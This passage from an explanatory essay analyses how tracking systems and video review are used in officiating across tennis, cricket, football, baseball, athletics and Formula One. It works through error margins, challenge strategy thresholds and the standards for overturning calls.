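The official's average accuracy would overstate how reliable they are on this call. Over all balls landing within 100 mm of the edge, spread evenly, the same imaginary official would be right 92% of the time. That level of skill is plausible. According to *From prediction to execution*, a review of AI in badminton, a model fitted to challenged tennis calls from 2006 and 2007 predicted that about 8% of calls in that band would be wrong. But if we used 92% in Bayes' rule, the odds that the ball was out would become 2.05 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or 0.18 to 1. The probability that it was out would fall to 0.15, and the official would seem to have refuted the machine.

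This is a mistake because most of the 92% comes from easy balls. Anyone with decent eyesight can see that a ball 80 mm out is out, so getting that call right is very little evidence of skill at 2 mm, where this official is right only 54% of the time. Real officials also do worse close to the line. Before players could challenge, officials got about 25% of balls landing up to 20 mm out wrong, compared with roughly 14% of all balls within 100 mm of the line, based on Almog and colleagues' figures.

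The answer depends somewhat on the assumptions. If the machine's average error is 2.6 mm, the probability based on its reading alone rises from 0.67 to 0.73. If the official tends to call close balls out, an "in" from that official is stronger evidence. If a skidding ball fools the eye in the way Hawk-Eye's maker describes, the official's "out" on a fast shot is weaker evidence. But under any reasonable assumptions, an official with 20 mm errors can't settle a question about 2 mm.

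### Predicting a ball that never arrived

In cricket, the machine often has to predict as well as measure. A batter can be out "leg before wicket", or lbw, if the ball hits their leg pad when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three upright sticks behind them. The pad stops the ball before it reaches the stumps, so the system has to track the ball from its bounce to the pad and extend that path.

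Small tracking errors grow when the system extends the ball's path. Suppose a simplified system fixes the ball's position at two points 60 cm apart, with the first reading 3 mm too far left and the second 3 mm too far right. The direction is then off by 6 mm over 60 cm, or 10 mm for every metre. If the stumps are another 2 m away, the prediction will be 23 mm off there. If the two points were 1.2 m apart, the same errors would put it only 13 mm off. Real systems use more than two readings, which helps, but errors still grow with distance. The worst case is a ball that bounces just in front of the batter and hits a pad far from the stumps.

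One advantage of predictions is that a company can test them on balls that nobody stops. In 2003 Hawkins described trials in which a machine bowled thousands of balls and Hawk-Eye used only the film up to about two metres before the stumps. He said its predictions came within about 5 mm of the real point of impact. In 2006 he said the error stayed within 20 mm even when the ball hit the batter very soon after bouncing. Collins and Evans, who quote both figures, could find no published account of how the errors were distributed.

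Cricket also has a rule for close predictions, called "umpire's call". When a team asks for a review and the predicted path only clips the stumps, the umpire's original decision stands, whether it was "out" or "not out". Two identical balls can therefore lead to different results because two umpires saw them differently. Ben Stokes, England's captain, called for the rule to be abolished during the 2024 tour of India, saying, "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps." His teammate Zak Crawley had been given out on umpire's call, although a faulty graphic showed the ball missing.

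Prediction error doesn't justify umpire's call very well, although people often defend the rule as an allowance for it. In recent versions of the rule, a review overturns "not out" only if at least half the ball (about 36 mm) would have hit the stumps. If the predicted path falls just short of that standard, the prediction would have to be wrong by nearly 36 mm for the ball to miss altogether, whereas Hawkins's own worst case was 20 mm.

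The rule is also one-sided. If the system predicts that the ball would miss the stump by 3 mm, the review overturns an "out", although that prediction is just as doubtful as one that the ball would clip the stump by 3 mm. A true margin of doubt would extend on both sides of the edge. Hawkins also said on *The Analyst* that the system is "a lot, lot more accurate" than the umpire's call area, and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need the rule. He has an interest in saying so, but the rule's one-sidedness supports him.

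Continuity is a better argument. Umpires traditionally gave batters the benefit of the doubt, and a ball that would have just brushed the outside of leg stump felt "not out" to everyone. Collins and Evans report a worry that following the predictions literally would lead to many more dismissals and much shorter matches, with serious financial consequences for the sport. They suggest that machines should reproduce officials' consistent habits and remove only their random mistakes. For lbw, that could mean judging the predicted path against a smaller set of virtual stumps.

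But a smaller target would keep the game familiar without umpire's call, and it would give the same answer for the same ball whatever the umpire said. So keeping the game familiar can be a reason for a stricter standard for "out", but it isn't a reason for the initial call to matter.

The remaining reason for the umpire's call rule is to protect umpires' authority. Hawkins says that umpires opposed reviews because they didn't want the technology to show them up, and that David Richardson, who was responsible for bringing in the system at the International Cricket Council, had to win them over. The original umpire's call area matched the margin that the council already used when marking its umpires, so a review wouldn't overturn a mistake that wouldn't have counted against them in their assessments. Protecting their authority may well be a good reason for the rule, though it isn't evidence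 about where the ball was going. Umpires have to control a match for up to five days, which is harder when reviews keep reversing their decisions over a few millimetres.

Collins has gone further in defending restraint, arguing in abstracts on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page that justice in officiating is different from accuracy. He and Evans also say there that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. They have a point about the display, since "umpire's call" at least tells viewers that a decision was close. But it also labels many decisions as close when the machine's reading leaves very little doubt, if its maker's figures are right.

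### Offside between two frames

Offside in football depends on where the players were when a teammate played the ball, so an error in timing that moment causes an error in their measured positions. Video at 50 frames a second leaves 0.02 seconds between frames. If an attacker sprints towards goal while a defender runs the other way, their relative speed can reach 10 metres a second. At that speed, they move 20 cm relative to each other between frames.

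If the video official picks the frame nearest to the kick, any error up to 10 cm either way is equally likely, so the errors don't follow a bell curve. If the official always picks the first frame that shows the foot on the ball, the frame is never early but may be late enough to cause an error of up to 20 cm. In this example, that systematically counts against the attacker, who has moved further ahead by then.

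Even so, video may well be an improvement on assistant referees, who get one or two in every ten offside decisions wrong, according to *The Moral Gatekeeper*, a paper on VAR.

At the 2022 men's World Cup, the cameras in FIFA's semi-automated system still recorded the players' positions 50 times a second, but a sensor inside the ball sent data 500 times a second. That cuts the uncertainty about the moment of the kick to 0.002 seconds, or 2 cm at the same relative speed. Software still has to estimate where the players were between camera frames, but this is fairly easy because a running player can't change speed much in a fiftieth of a second. Finding the exact edge of a shoulder or a boot is probably harder.

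The Premier League allows for the remaining doubt by giving attackers a 5 cm tolerance, which it kept when it adopted semi-automated offside in April 2025. At 10 metres a second, 5 cm takes 0.005 seconds to cover, so the tolerance would not have covered the worst timing errors on video shot at 50 frames a second, but it would cover much more with a faster ball sensor.

A 5 cm tolerance still leaves close calls, because a player measured at 5.1 cm offside is penalised and one at 4.9 cm isn't. But it makes errors more likely to favour the attacker. An attacker who was level loses a goal only if the measurement is off by more than 5 cm, while some goals that were truly offside will stand.

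### A tenth of a second

Sprinting has no tolerance of this kind. Sensors in the starting blocks measure each runner's reaction time, and athletics treats anything below 0.1 seconds as a false start, on the theory that nobody can react to the gun that quickly, so the runner must have guessed. At the 2022 World Championships in Eugene, Oregon, the American hurdler Devon Allen reacted in 0.101 seconds in his semi-final, and officials let him run on. In the final he reacted in 0.099 seconds, and they disqualified him.

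The theory behind the limit was already in doubt. In a 2009 study for the sport's governing body, Paavo Komi and colleagues tested a small group of Finnish sprinters and recommended lowering the limit to 0.080 or 0.085 seconds. If they were right, a reaction time of 0.099 seconds is fast but quite possible without guessing.

The Eugene championships raised a separate doubt about calibration. Observers noticed that reaction times in several sprint events were unusually fast compared with earlier championships. The athletes may have reacted faster, but recorded reaction times also depend on the equipment. The software registers the start of a push when the force on the blocks reaches a threshold, and a slightly lower threshold makes every athlete look quicker.

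A small shift in the readings would matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 0.140 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.015. About 4 starts in 1,000 would fall below 0.1 seconds. If the equipment records every reaction time as 0.01 seconds too short, that rises to about 23 in 1,000.

The fast times don't prove that the equipment was wrong. A proper test would time the same starts with both the blocks and a second, trusted system and compare the results, much as tennis compares its tracking with high-speed video. Without that comparison, the third decimal place in Allen's 0.099 looks more exact than it is. The limit was still 0.1 seconds at the Paris Olympics two years later.

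## Decide who can ask for a review, and how often

Unless a tracking system makes every call itself, it corrects an error only when something prompts a review. A player or coach can prompt one, and so can the official who made the call, a second official who checks every incident of a certain kind, and software that picks out cases for people to examine. These kinds of review find different errors and take different amounts of time.

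| Who or what starts the review | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player or coach | Mistakes that someone on the harmed side noticed | Mistakes nobody noticed or thought worth the risk, and all mistakes after the challenges run out | One stoppage per request |
| Official who made the call | Calls the official had doubts about | Confident mistakes | One stoppage per doubt |
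| Second official who checks everything | Mistakes visible on video, if they are of a kind the rules allow to be reviewed | Other kinds of mistake, and those the second official gets wrong too | Little for routine checks, much more for close ones |
| Software that filters cases | Anything the software flags, whichever side it hurts | Real offences that the software discards | Little or none during play, but people must examine what it flags |

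Cricket umpires often ask for reviews of their own calls. When a fielder breaks the stumps as a batter runs to safety, the umpire can pass the decision to a third umpire, who has replays. An umpire loses little by asking, and a visible mistake makes him look foolish, so he has good reason to ask about anything close. But he won't ask about a call he feels sure of. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Nadal had a reason to question the call, but the officials didn't.

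### Two challenges a team

MLB relies on players to request reviews of ball and strike calls. A team has two challenges and loses one only when the review confirms the umpire's call, so it can keep challenging as long as it is right. In the first 1,068 games of the 2026 season, a team made nine challenges in one game three times, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

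A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left gets one for that inning. Nobody can challenge while a position player is pitching, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, MLB's statistics page. Teams sometimes send a fielder to pitch when a game is already lost, to spare their regular pitchers. Players took a while to get used to keeping count of their challenges. In the season's first full week, Washington's Jorbit Vivas tapped his helmet to challenge when his team had already used both, according to the Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*.

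Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games from Opening Day to 24 August, or 4.28 a game, and 53.6% of them succeeded. Only about 1% of games had no challenge. The regular season ended with 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Of these, 5,686 succeeded, which is about 2.3 corrected calls a game.

Catchers succeeded with 59% of their challenges, batters with 49% and pitchers with 40%. The catcher crouches directly behind the plate. The pitcher is at least 50 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Pitchers seldom challenge.

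Teams challenged more often as the year went on, from 3.76 times a game in March to 4.61 in September, and most of the increase came from catchers. Teams have challenged even more often in the postseason, and batters have had more success than in the regular season, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). The postseason has far fewer games, so chance could explain some of the difference.

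A limit on failed challenges matters most when reviews are slow. MLB also lets teams ask for video review of other plays, such as whether a runner was safe, and people in a replay room study the footage. In 2026, teams asked for 1,294 of these reviews, about one every two games, and they took an average of 1 minute 25 seconds each. If teams had asked for them as often as they challenged ball-strike calls, the reviews would have added about six minutes to a game.

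### When a challenge is worth the risk

A player who challenges is making a bet. Call the chance that the umpire was wrong p. If the challenge succeeds, the team gains G, the amount by which the new call improves its chances of winning, and it keeps the challenge. If it fails, the call stands and the team loses V, the value of having that challenge for the rest of the game. On average, the bet pays when

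p × G > (1 − p) × V

which rearranges to

p > V ÷ (G + V)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that overturning a strike in the fourth inning would raise a team's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and that losing the challenge would lower it by 1 point. The batter should challenge if he thinks the chance that the umpire was wrong is above 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or 33%. At 40%, he will probably lose the challenge, but he should still make it because the average gain, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, is larger than the average loss, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points.

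On a less important pitch, where an overturn would add only half a point, the threshold rises to 67%. With the bases loaded and the call deciding between a walk and a strikeout, an overturn might add 8 points, and the threshold drops to 11%. On what would be the last pitch of the game, a saved challenge has no future value, so any chance of success justifies using it.

Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players much the same advice: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have." (Leverage is baseball's term for how much a situation can swing the result.)

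Players seem to roughly follow the rule. Over the season, teams made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth inning they made 1,366 and won 40%, as one would expect if they saved challenges early and took more risks with them late. Over the 1,068 games that Baseball Reference covers, batters won 62% of their challenges on pitches thrown with one ball and no strikes, when little was at stake. They won only 37% with three balls and two strikes, when the call ended the batter's turn.

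The last challenge should also be worth more than the one before it, since a team with two may never need both. In the ninth inning, teams with one challenge left won 46% of their challenges, compared with 36% for teams with two left, which suggests that teams were choosier with their last one. In the first seven innings, the two rates were nearly the same.

Letting teams keep successful challenges substantially lowers how confident a player needs to be to justify one. If every challenge were used up, a team would gain p × G on average and always lose V, so the threshold would be V ÷ G. In the fourth-inning example, that is 50% instead of 33%. Under MLB's rule, a player who is certain that the umpire is wrong always has a reason to challenge. Without that rule, even a certain batter should not challenge the pitch worth half a point, because V is larger than G.

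### Why a success rate can't show whether players challenge too little

A 50% chance of success is the break-even point only when an overturn is worth as much as the challenge (G = V). When an overturn is worth twice as much, a player breaks even at 33%. CBS Sports used the 50% figure when it described batters, who were then winning 47% of their challenges, as under the "50/50 break-even line".

The second problem is that the threshold applies to each call, while a success rate is an average over many. Suppose a catcher faces 20 doubtful calls, spread over many games in a season. He is 90% sure that ten of them are wrong and 50% sure about the other ten, and he judges his chances correctly. G is still 2 points and V is still 1. If he challenges only the ten he is surest of, he succeeds 90% of the time and gains his team 10 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) = 17 points. If he challenges all 20, his success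 rate falls to 70%, but he gains his team 22 points.

Players could be challenging too little, too much or about the right amount and still have a success rate of 54%. To find out whether they challenge too little, we would need to know how likely they were to succeed on the calls they only just decided not to challenge.

The 2026 catchers look a lot like this example. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto had the highest success rate among those with at least 75 challenges, at 81%, but isn't among the six leaders in runs prevented that KSL lists. Three of those six had success rates of only 47% or 48%, among the lowest of the regular challengers. William Contreras of Milwaukee, who led with 5.2 runs, made 185 challenges and won 57%. (If the figure for runs leaves out the cost of the challenges a catcher lost, it flatters the bold ones.)

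Success rates are more informative alongside how often each side challenges. Lee and colleagues found that fielding teams challenged a larger share of the calls they could have overturned than batting teams did, and also won a larger share of their challenges. We would expect this if catchers have a better view of pitches than batters. If both saw pitches equally well and catchers took more risks, catchers would succeed less often.

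### How close tennis players came to the best strategy

*On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) derives the threshold above and tests whether players followed it. The main analysis uses 2,008 challenges from umpires' records of 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. Players usually had two challenges a set, kept a challenge if it succeeded, and got one more for a tiebreak. Their challenges succeeded 38% of the time.

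The records covered only the calls that players had challenged, so Abramitzky and colleagues couldn't see which calls players had let stand. Instead, they inferred how certain players needed to be from how often their challenges succeeded. If players demand less certainty on important points, they should lose more of their challenges there, and they did. Players won 56% of challenges when one of them led 40–0, but 33% at 40–40. They won 27% in tiebreaks, compared with 39% in other games.

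This inference assumes that close calls are equally hard to judge throughout a match. If tired players see less well, their challenges would succeed less often late in a set even if they were no more willing to challenge. But fatigue wouldn't easily explain the gap between 40–0 and 40–40, since both scores can come up at any time.

Abramitzky and colleagues then estimated V by modelling a match as a series of points, each of which the server had a fixed chance of winning. They worked backwards from the end of the match to calculate the value of each score and each remaining challenge. An earlier study of televised matches had found that about 2% of points involved a close call. At the average challenged point, with 28 points left in the set, a player who lost his last challenge would therefore have a 45% chance of facing another close call that he couldn't contest. With six points left, the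 chance would be 12%.

Players challenged less often than they would have under the model's best strategy, but their challenges still raised their chance of winning a match by 1.55 percentage points, which was 97% of the maximum possible gain. A more naive strategy would have achieved only 75% of that maximum.

Both findings can be true because an overcautious player tends to leave alone calls just above the threshold for challenging, where a challenge gains very little. In the fourth-inning example, challenging a call with a 36% chance of being wrong gains 0.08 points on average, and challenging one with a 90% chance gains 1.7.

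The exact figures depend on how often players would succeed if they challenged every close call. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate just under 30%, based on 37 challenges where the player had no reason to save the challenge. The sample is small, but they report that the result held under other reasonable assumptions.

They also suggest why players held back. Commentators treat a high success rate as good use of the system, and a bad challenge can be embarrassing. One BBC analyst recalled 15,000 fans sniggering when Marat Safin challenged a serve at Wimbledon that had landed almost 40 cm in. Embarrassment has the same effect as a higher V, so a player who feels it needs to be more certain before he challenges.

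Some players were far more reluctant to challenge than others. The vision researcher George Mather found that one player in the top ten had made seven challenges in 15 tournaments and another had made 52 (University of Sussex, 2008). He advised players to use their full allowance. That is good advice at the end of a set, when an unused challenge is about to expire, but earlier in the set a player may be right to keep it.

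Tennis challenges caused little delay, as each took 20 to 30 seconds. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reports that men challenged fewer than nine calls a match at one Australian Open where players could make three incorrect challenges a set. At that rate, reviews would have taken at most four and a half minutes a match.

### The calls that baseball players left alone

Baseball's tracking data cover every pitch, so Lee and colleagues could examine both the calls that players challenged and those they didn't. They looked at 146,725 pitches on which the side that could object had at least one challenge left. Players challenged 7,381 of them, or 5%.

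Most of those calls were correct, so the low overall rate doesn't show that teams were timid. But when the umpire missed a call by one to three inches, batting teams challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the distance, and fielding teams challenged 31% to 65% of the time. These misses are far larger than the tracking system's typical error, so a challenge would almost certainly have succeeded.

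In the earlier invented example, challenges worked better than full automation when players contested eight of the umpire's ten mistakes, but not when they contested four. Real fielding teams seem to contest closer to four in ten mistakes than eight, and batting teams fewer than four, even when the call is wrong by an inch or more.

The players may still have chosen well, since they don't see the measurement before they decide. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of an overturn in two ways, once from the pitch's exact position and once from what a player could know at the time. They trained each model on earlier months and applied it to the next, so that no model was tested on the pitches used to build it. Over much of the range of estimated chances, challenge rates varied by about 21 percentage points with the estimate based on what players could know, but by only about 6 points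 with the estimate based on exact position.

Players let many calls go even when the available information strongly favoured an overturn. This is better evidence that they challenge too little than the 54% success rate is, because the rule would have them challenge nearly every call with a high chance of success. But a player has about two seconds to decide, and he may not notice everything a model can work out from the available information. He may also be saving the challenge, though this seems to explain less of the behaviour, because teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, except when an overturn already looked likely.

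Practice might help players more than a larger allowance of challenges. In Korea, where the system rules on every pitch, some teams relay its readings to their players with hand signals or a numbered board that shows part of the zone. In MLB, players learn the system's ruling only on challenged pitches, which aren't typical, because somebody already suspected a mistake. Some batters don't challenge, so they get no feedback from challenges of their own. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to the plate 686 times in the regular season without challenging a pitch, and said he would consider it in the World Series.

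### A coach's request or a check of everything

Football is trying both ways of starting a review. Under VAR, video officials check every incident. Football Video Support, a cheaper system on trial, has no officials doing this, so in most cases someone has to request a review.

Only the head coach, or a stand-in if the coach is absent, can request a review. According to FIFA (2025), football's world governing body, the coach does so immediately after the incident by twirling a finger in the air and handing a card to the fourth official, who works from the touchline. A player who saw something can ask the coach to request a review. Coaches can request reviews of goals, penalties and direct red cards, but not second yellow cards.

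Football Video Support has a review allowance similar to baseball's. FIFA's *Football Video Support Protocol*, written for the 2024 women's under-20 World Cup, gives each team two requests a match and a third if the match goes to extra time. A coach can't withdraw a request after handing over the request card. According to FIFA's *What is Football Video Support?*, a team keeps its request if the referee changes the decision.

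The same threshold applies, but football has few goals, so one decision can matter a lot. Suppose a penalty in a level match would raise a team's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and keeping the request is worth 3 points. The coach should ask whenever the chance of success is above 3 ÷ 28, or 11%. In the last minutes, the coach should ask about almost anything that could plausibly help. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, coaches should expect to lose most of their requests, and a low success rate wouldn't be a sign of abuse.

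A coach stands a long way from much of the play, so he may miss a shirt-pull at the far post unless the player tells him. A VAR looking at several camera angles is more likely to catch it, and can also catch an offence that neither team saw. Under Football Video Support, the fourth official partly makes up for this by checking the footage after every goal and alerting the referee to any clear and obvious offence by the attackers. If the fourth official misses one, either coach can still use a request.

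VAR costs more than Football Video Support, because somebody has to watch every match. The IFAB, the board that writes football's laws, calls Football Video Support a cost-effective alternative. Checking everything also gives officials more chances to intervene. STV News reports that some fans think VAR has moved from correcting clear mistakes to examining plays in forensic detail. At the meeting where the board widened VAR's checks, it also announced a two-year review of the system, and the English FA's chief executive, Mark Bullingham, hinted that football could move towards challenges.

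Under a request system, play stops for a review only if one side thinks challenging a call is worth the risk. This avoids many trivial corrections, but it also misses serious errors that a coach didn't see. A league that can afford video officials could check every goal automatically and review other calls only on request.

### Software that sorts Formula One's cases

A Formula One driver who puts all four wheels over the white line at the edge of the track breaks the rules and may lose the lap time. At the Austrian Grand Prix in July 2023, four people had to deal with some 1,200 possible breaches, according to *Formula One trials AI to tackle track limits breaches* (Baldwin, 2023). By the Qatar race in October, eight people were doing this work. They monitored 820 passes through corners and sent 141 reports to the officials running the race. Those officials deleted 51 laps, so about 6% of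 the monitored passes led to a penalty.

More staff didn't solve the problem. Some breaches at the race in Austin that October went unpunished, and the stewards called their inability to enforce the limits at one corner "completely unsatisfactory".

In November, the sport's governing body, the FIA, began trials of computer vision software that works out how many pixels of a car's shape lie beyond the edge of the track. Tim Malyon, the FIA's head of remote operations, compared it to cancer screening. He said the aim there is for software to rule out the 80% of scans that are clearly healthy, so that trained people have more time for the other 20%.

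The FIA's cases may be harder than that comparison suggests. Anderson (2023), in *FIA developing AI to help fix F1 track limits disasters*, says the AI is aimed at incidents close enough to need a proper human review, which people then dismiss. Dismissing those correctly takes more precision than dismissing incidents where the car never came near the line.

By 2026 the filtering had gone much further. The FIA says computer vision has cut the number of cases needing human involvement by 95% (*How the FIA will use AI*, 2026). This season's system, Every Car All Turns, also uses data on each car's position. It can raise an alert when a car enters a virtual zone beside the track, strays from the usual racing line or loses time on a short stretch, so it can flag a possible breach at a corner with no suitable camera.

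People still evaluate the "strikes" a driver builds up and the black-and-white warning flag. Chris Bentley of the FIA describes the change as a move from a manual to a semi-automatic process. The process doesn't stop the race, and a team can hear of a possible breach within seconds.

The weak point is that the software could discard a real breach and nobody might ever look at it, whereas thousands of spectators may have seen a bad call that a player missed. The 95% figure measures how much work the software saves, so it would be just as high if the software were discarding real breaches along with the false alarms.

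The FIA could measure this by having people check a random sample of the discarded cases. Suppose software had discarded 95% of Austria's 1,200 cases, or 1,140. If reviewers checked 100 of those and found no breaches, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the discarded cases were breaches, but that could still mean up to 34 missed breaches. If they checked 100 at each of 20 similar races and found none, the limit would fall to about two a race, provided the software worked equally well at every track.

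## Set how strong the evidence must be to change a call, and who has the last word

The right standard for changing a call on review depends on whether leaving a wrong call alone or reversing a right one does more harm. In baseball, the tracking system's reading replaces the umpire's call, however small the margin. In football, the referee is supposed to change a call only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident.

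Call the chance that the initial call was wrong p. Leaving a wrong call costs a, and reversing a right one costs b. Keeping the call then costs p × a on average, and reversing it costs (1 − p) × b. As with a player's decision to challenge, comparing the two averages gives a threshold. Reversing is cheaper when

p > b ÷ (a + b)

If overturning a correct call is as bad as leaving a wrong one, the threshold is 0.5, so the officials should pick the more likely answer. If overturning a correct call is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. It reaches 0.95 only if overturning a correct call is 19 times as bad.

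As an invented example, suppose video officials review ten disputed penalty decisions and estimate the chances that the referee was wrong at 98%, 90%, 85%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If these estimates are sound, 5.58 of the ten calls are wrong on average. The table shows the results under each threshold, with harm measured in units of a.

| Reverse above | Calls reversed | Wrong calls corrected | Right calls spoilt | Wrong calls left | Cost if b = a | Cost if b = 4a | Cost if b = 19a |
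|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.58 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 6.68 | 27.98 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 2.85 | 3.12 | 3.93 | 7.98 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.98 |

Each of the three thresholds does the least total harm when errors are weighted in the way that justifies it. The strictest one changes almost no correct calls to wrong ones, but it leaves more than four in five of the wrong calls uncorrected.

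English football prefers a high bar for overturning a referee's call. Pro Ref, which oversees England's elite referees, wants video officials to leave calls to the referee wherever possible, according to The Irish Times' *Pro Ref tells Manchester City penalty claim at Arsenal should have been reviewed* (2026). Premier League clubs widely support this, and 20% of them asked last summer for an even higher bar.

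The referee was close to the play and may have noticed something the cameras missed, which is a reason to lower p, the estimated chance that he was wrong. People often use this to defend a high threshold, but if the video officials have already allowed for it in p, raising the threshold as well counts the same advantage twice. A better argument for a high threshold is that a wrong reversal probably does more damage to trust in officials than an ordinary mistake, because they have stopped the match to get the call right. That is a reason to set b higher than a. But a team loses the same penalty whether the referee misses it or a video official talks him out of it, so it is hard to see how b could be 19 times a.

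A high bar for changing a call means officials will sometimes knowingly leave a mistake alone. This season, the referee gave Sunderland a penalty against Arsenal for holding, although the Sunderland player had been holding too. Sportal.bg's *След поредните спорове около ВАР* reports that the panel that grades Premier League decisions voted 5–0 that the penalty was wrong, but 3–2 that the mistake wasn't clear enough for the video official to step in. The votes are consistent because a member could think the referee was probably wrong but that "probably" wasn't enough to justify stepping in.

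### What delay adds

Changing a call usually holds up the match. If the delay costs d, a reversal has to save more than that, and the threshold becomes

p > (b + d) ÷ (a + b)

Suppose d is 0.3 times a. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and two of the six reversals in the table's top row are no longer worth making. If changing a correct call is four times as bad as leaving a wrong one, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.86, which rules out reversing the call with an 85% chance of error.

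Delay matters less when more depends on the call. Suppose a late penalty in a level match makes both mistakes ten times as harmful but the delay no worse. With a and b equal, the threshold is 10.3 ÷ 20, or about 0.52. An important call therefore justifies a longer review, but doesn't in principle need a laxer standard.

The Premier League has cut delays to an average of 36 seconds a match this season, from 46 in 2025–26, according to Sportal.bg, which asks whether the hurry is causing mistakes. Arsenal should have had a late penalty at Aston Villa, but the video official finished the check within seconds after wrongly concluding that the defender had played the ball first. One case can't show that faster checks are worse in general, but taking a few more seconds here would have added little delay.

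### How a VAR review runs

The protocol in force since July 2026 divides a review among several people. Daily Sabah reports that after the referee makes an initial call, which may be to let play continue, a video team checks the incident from a room at the stadium or at a central site. The team includes the VAR, one or more assistants, and operators who find the replays. They look at several angles at different speeds, and most checks end at this stage without a stoppage.

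If the footage suggests a serious error, the VAR tells the referee through a headset and recommends a review. Only the referee can start one. He normally waits for a suitable break in play and draws a rectangle in the air. Unless the question is factual, he normally watches selected footage on the monitor. He then makes the final decision, announces it to the crowd in many competitions, and restarts play. The review has no time limit because the protocol puts accuracy ahead of speed.

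The rules on what the VAR may review also reflect judgements about the harm that mistakes and delays cause. Under the new protocol, the VAR can help remove a second yellow card that was clearly wrong, but can't add one that the referee failed to show. It makes sense to treat the wrongful card as the worse mistake, because it leaves a team a player short when both teams should have stayed as they were. Competitions can also let the VAR correct a clearly wrong corner kick, but only if this doesn't delay the restart, however sure the VAR is.

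An error can be clear even if people can't see it. In the round of 32 at the 2026 men's World Cup, Croatia seemed to have equalised against Portugal in added time, but a sensor in the ball had picked up a slight touch by a Croatian player earlier in the move. Officials disallowed the goal for offside, although replays didn't show the touch, as Robson (2026) reports in *What to know about new rules and technology behind the World Cup's most contentious calls*. If the sensor was reliable, the initial call was very probably wrong, and officials should judge by that probability. The word "obvious" is confusing because it suggests that anybody watching would agree.

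The protocol's weakness is that it applies roughly the same standard to two different decisions. The VAR recommends a review, and the referee changes the call, when the error looks clear and obvious. But asking the referee to look again only causes a delay. If a second look always revealed the truth, it would be worthwhile whenever p × a was greater than d, which in this example means whenever the call had more than a 30% chance of being wrong. Real second looks are less reliable, so the threshold for recommending a review should be higher than 30%, though it could still be well below the threshold for reversing a call. The drawback is that referees would go to the monitor much more often, and the crowd would have to wait each time.

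### Embolo and the wrong kind of mistaken identity

The strength of the evidence matters only if the rules allow a review. On 11 July 2026, Switzerland had just equalised against Argentina in a World Cup quarter-final when the Swiss forward Breel Embolo fell under a challenge from Leandro Paredes. The referee, João Pinheiro, showed Paredes a yellow card. The VAR recommended a review, and after watching the replay, Pinheiro decided that Embolo had clearly faked the foul and showed him a yellow card instead. It was Embolo's second, so Switzerland went down to ten men. Argentina won 3–1 after extra time.

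The VAR can't normally add a missing second yellow card. The intervention relied instead on the "mistaken identity" clause, which the IFAB had widened for 2026 to cover cases where the referee penalises the wrong team and so shows a card to the wrong player. The card for Paredes made the review possible. If Pinheiro had given the foul without a card, Embolo would have stayed on the pitch, however plainly the video showed a dive.

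The clause probably didn't cover the incident. The IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* allows a review when another player, from either team, committed "the offence for which the card was shown". Pinheiro had shown the card for a foul. Embolo hadn't committed that foul, since the dive was a separate offence, and when the referee looked again he decided that nobody had.

Sixteen days later, the rule-makers stopped this use of the clause. The IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) explains that when a yellow card isn't a player's second, a review can only identify who committed the offence the referee penalised and can't change the offence. It adds that the World Cup's use of the clause against diving "was well received" and will form part of a wider review of the protocol, but that competitions may not use the clause that way until the wider review ends.

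The Swiss coach, Murat Yakin, said that the referee was wrong and that "this rule destroyed our game". The video may well have justified the finding that Embolo dived, since the referee looked again and called it clear. Yakin's complaint about the rule is stronger, because a player's dismissal shouldn't depend on whether the referee had first booked an opponent by mistake. A league playing under the July circular would have left Embolo on the pitch.

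### Gyökeres and the review that never happened

On 29 November 2026, Arsenal and Manchester City were level at 2–2 in the sixth minute of stoppage time when City's Joško Gvardiol headed a corner towards the goal. The ball hit Arsenal striker Viktor Gyökeres on the hand, and the goalkeeper kept it out. The referee, John Brooks, did not give a penalty. A City win would have cut Arsenal's lead at the top of the table from six points to three, according to Sports Illustrated's *Why Man City Were Not Awarded Last-Minute Penalty vs. Arsenal*.

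The league released part of the conversation that followed, which Goal's *Big controversy* reproduces. Brooks said the ball had possibly hit a hand but he didn't think it was deliberate. The VAR, Darren England, replied that it was the left hand, which was "tucked in", and confirmed the call without recommending a review. The former Arsenal player Ian Wright asked whether the officials had even seen the right hand.

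City wrote to Pro Ref the next day about five incidents in the match. By Wednesday, Pro Ref had privately accepted that England should have recommended a review of the handball, though it didn't apologise for what it regarded as a subjective decision. It reportedly acknowledged no other error.

Pro Ref's admission means that the incident met even its own high standard for a review. A laxer standard might have made a review more likely, but the existing one should already have led to one, and England seems to have misapplied it. According to Sportal.bg, the league also discourages VARs from stepping in on handball unless the offence is beyond dispute, which may have made it easier to agree with the referee than to contradict him.

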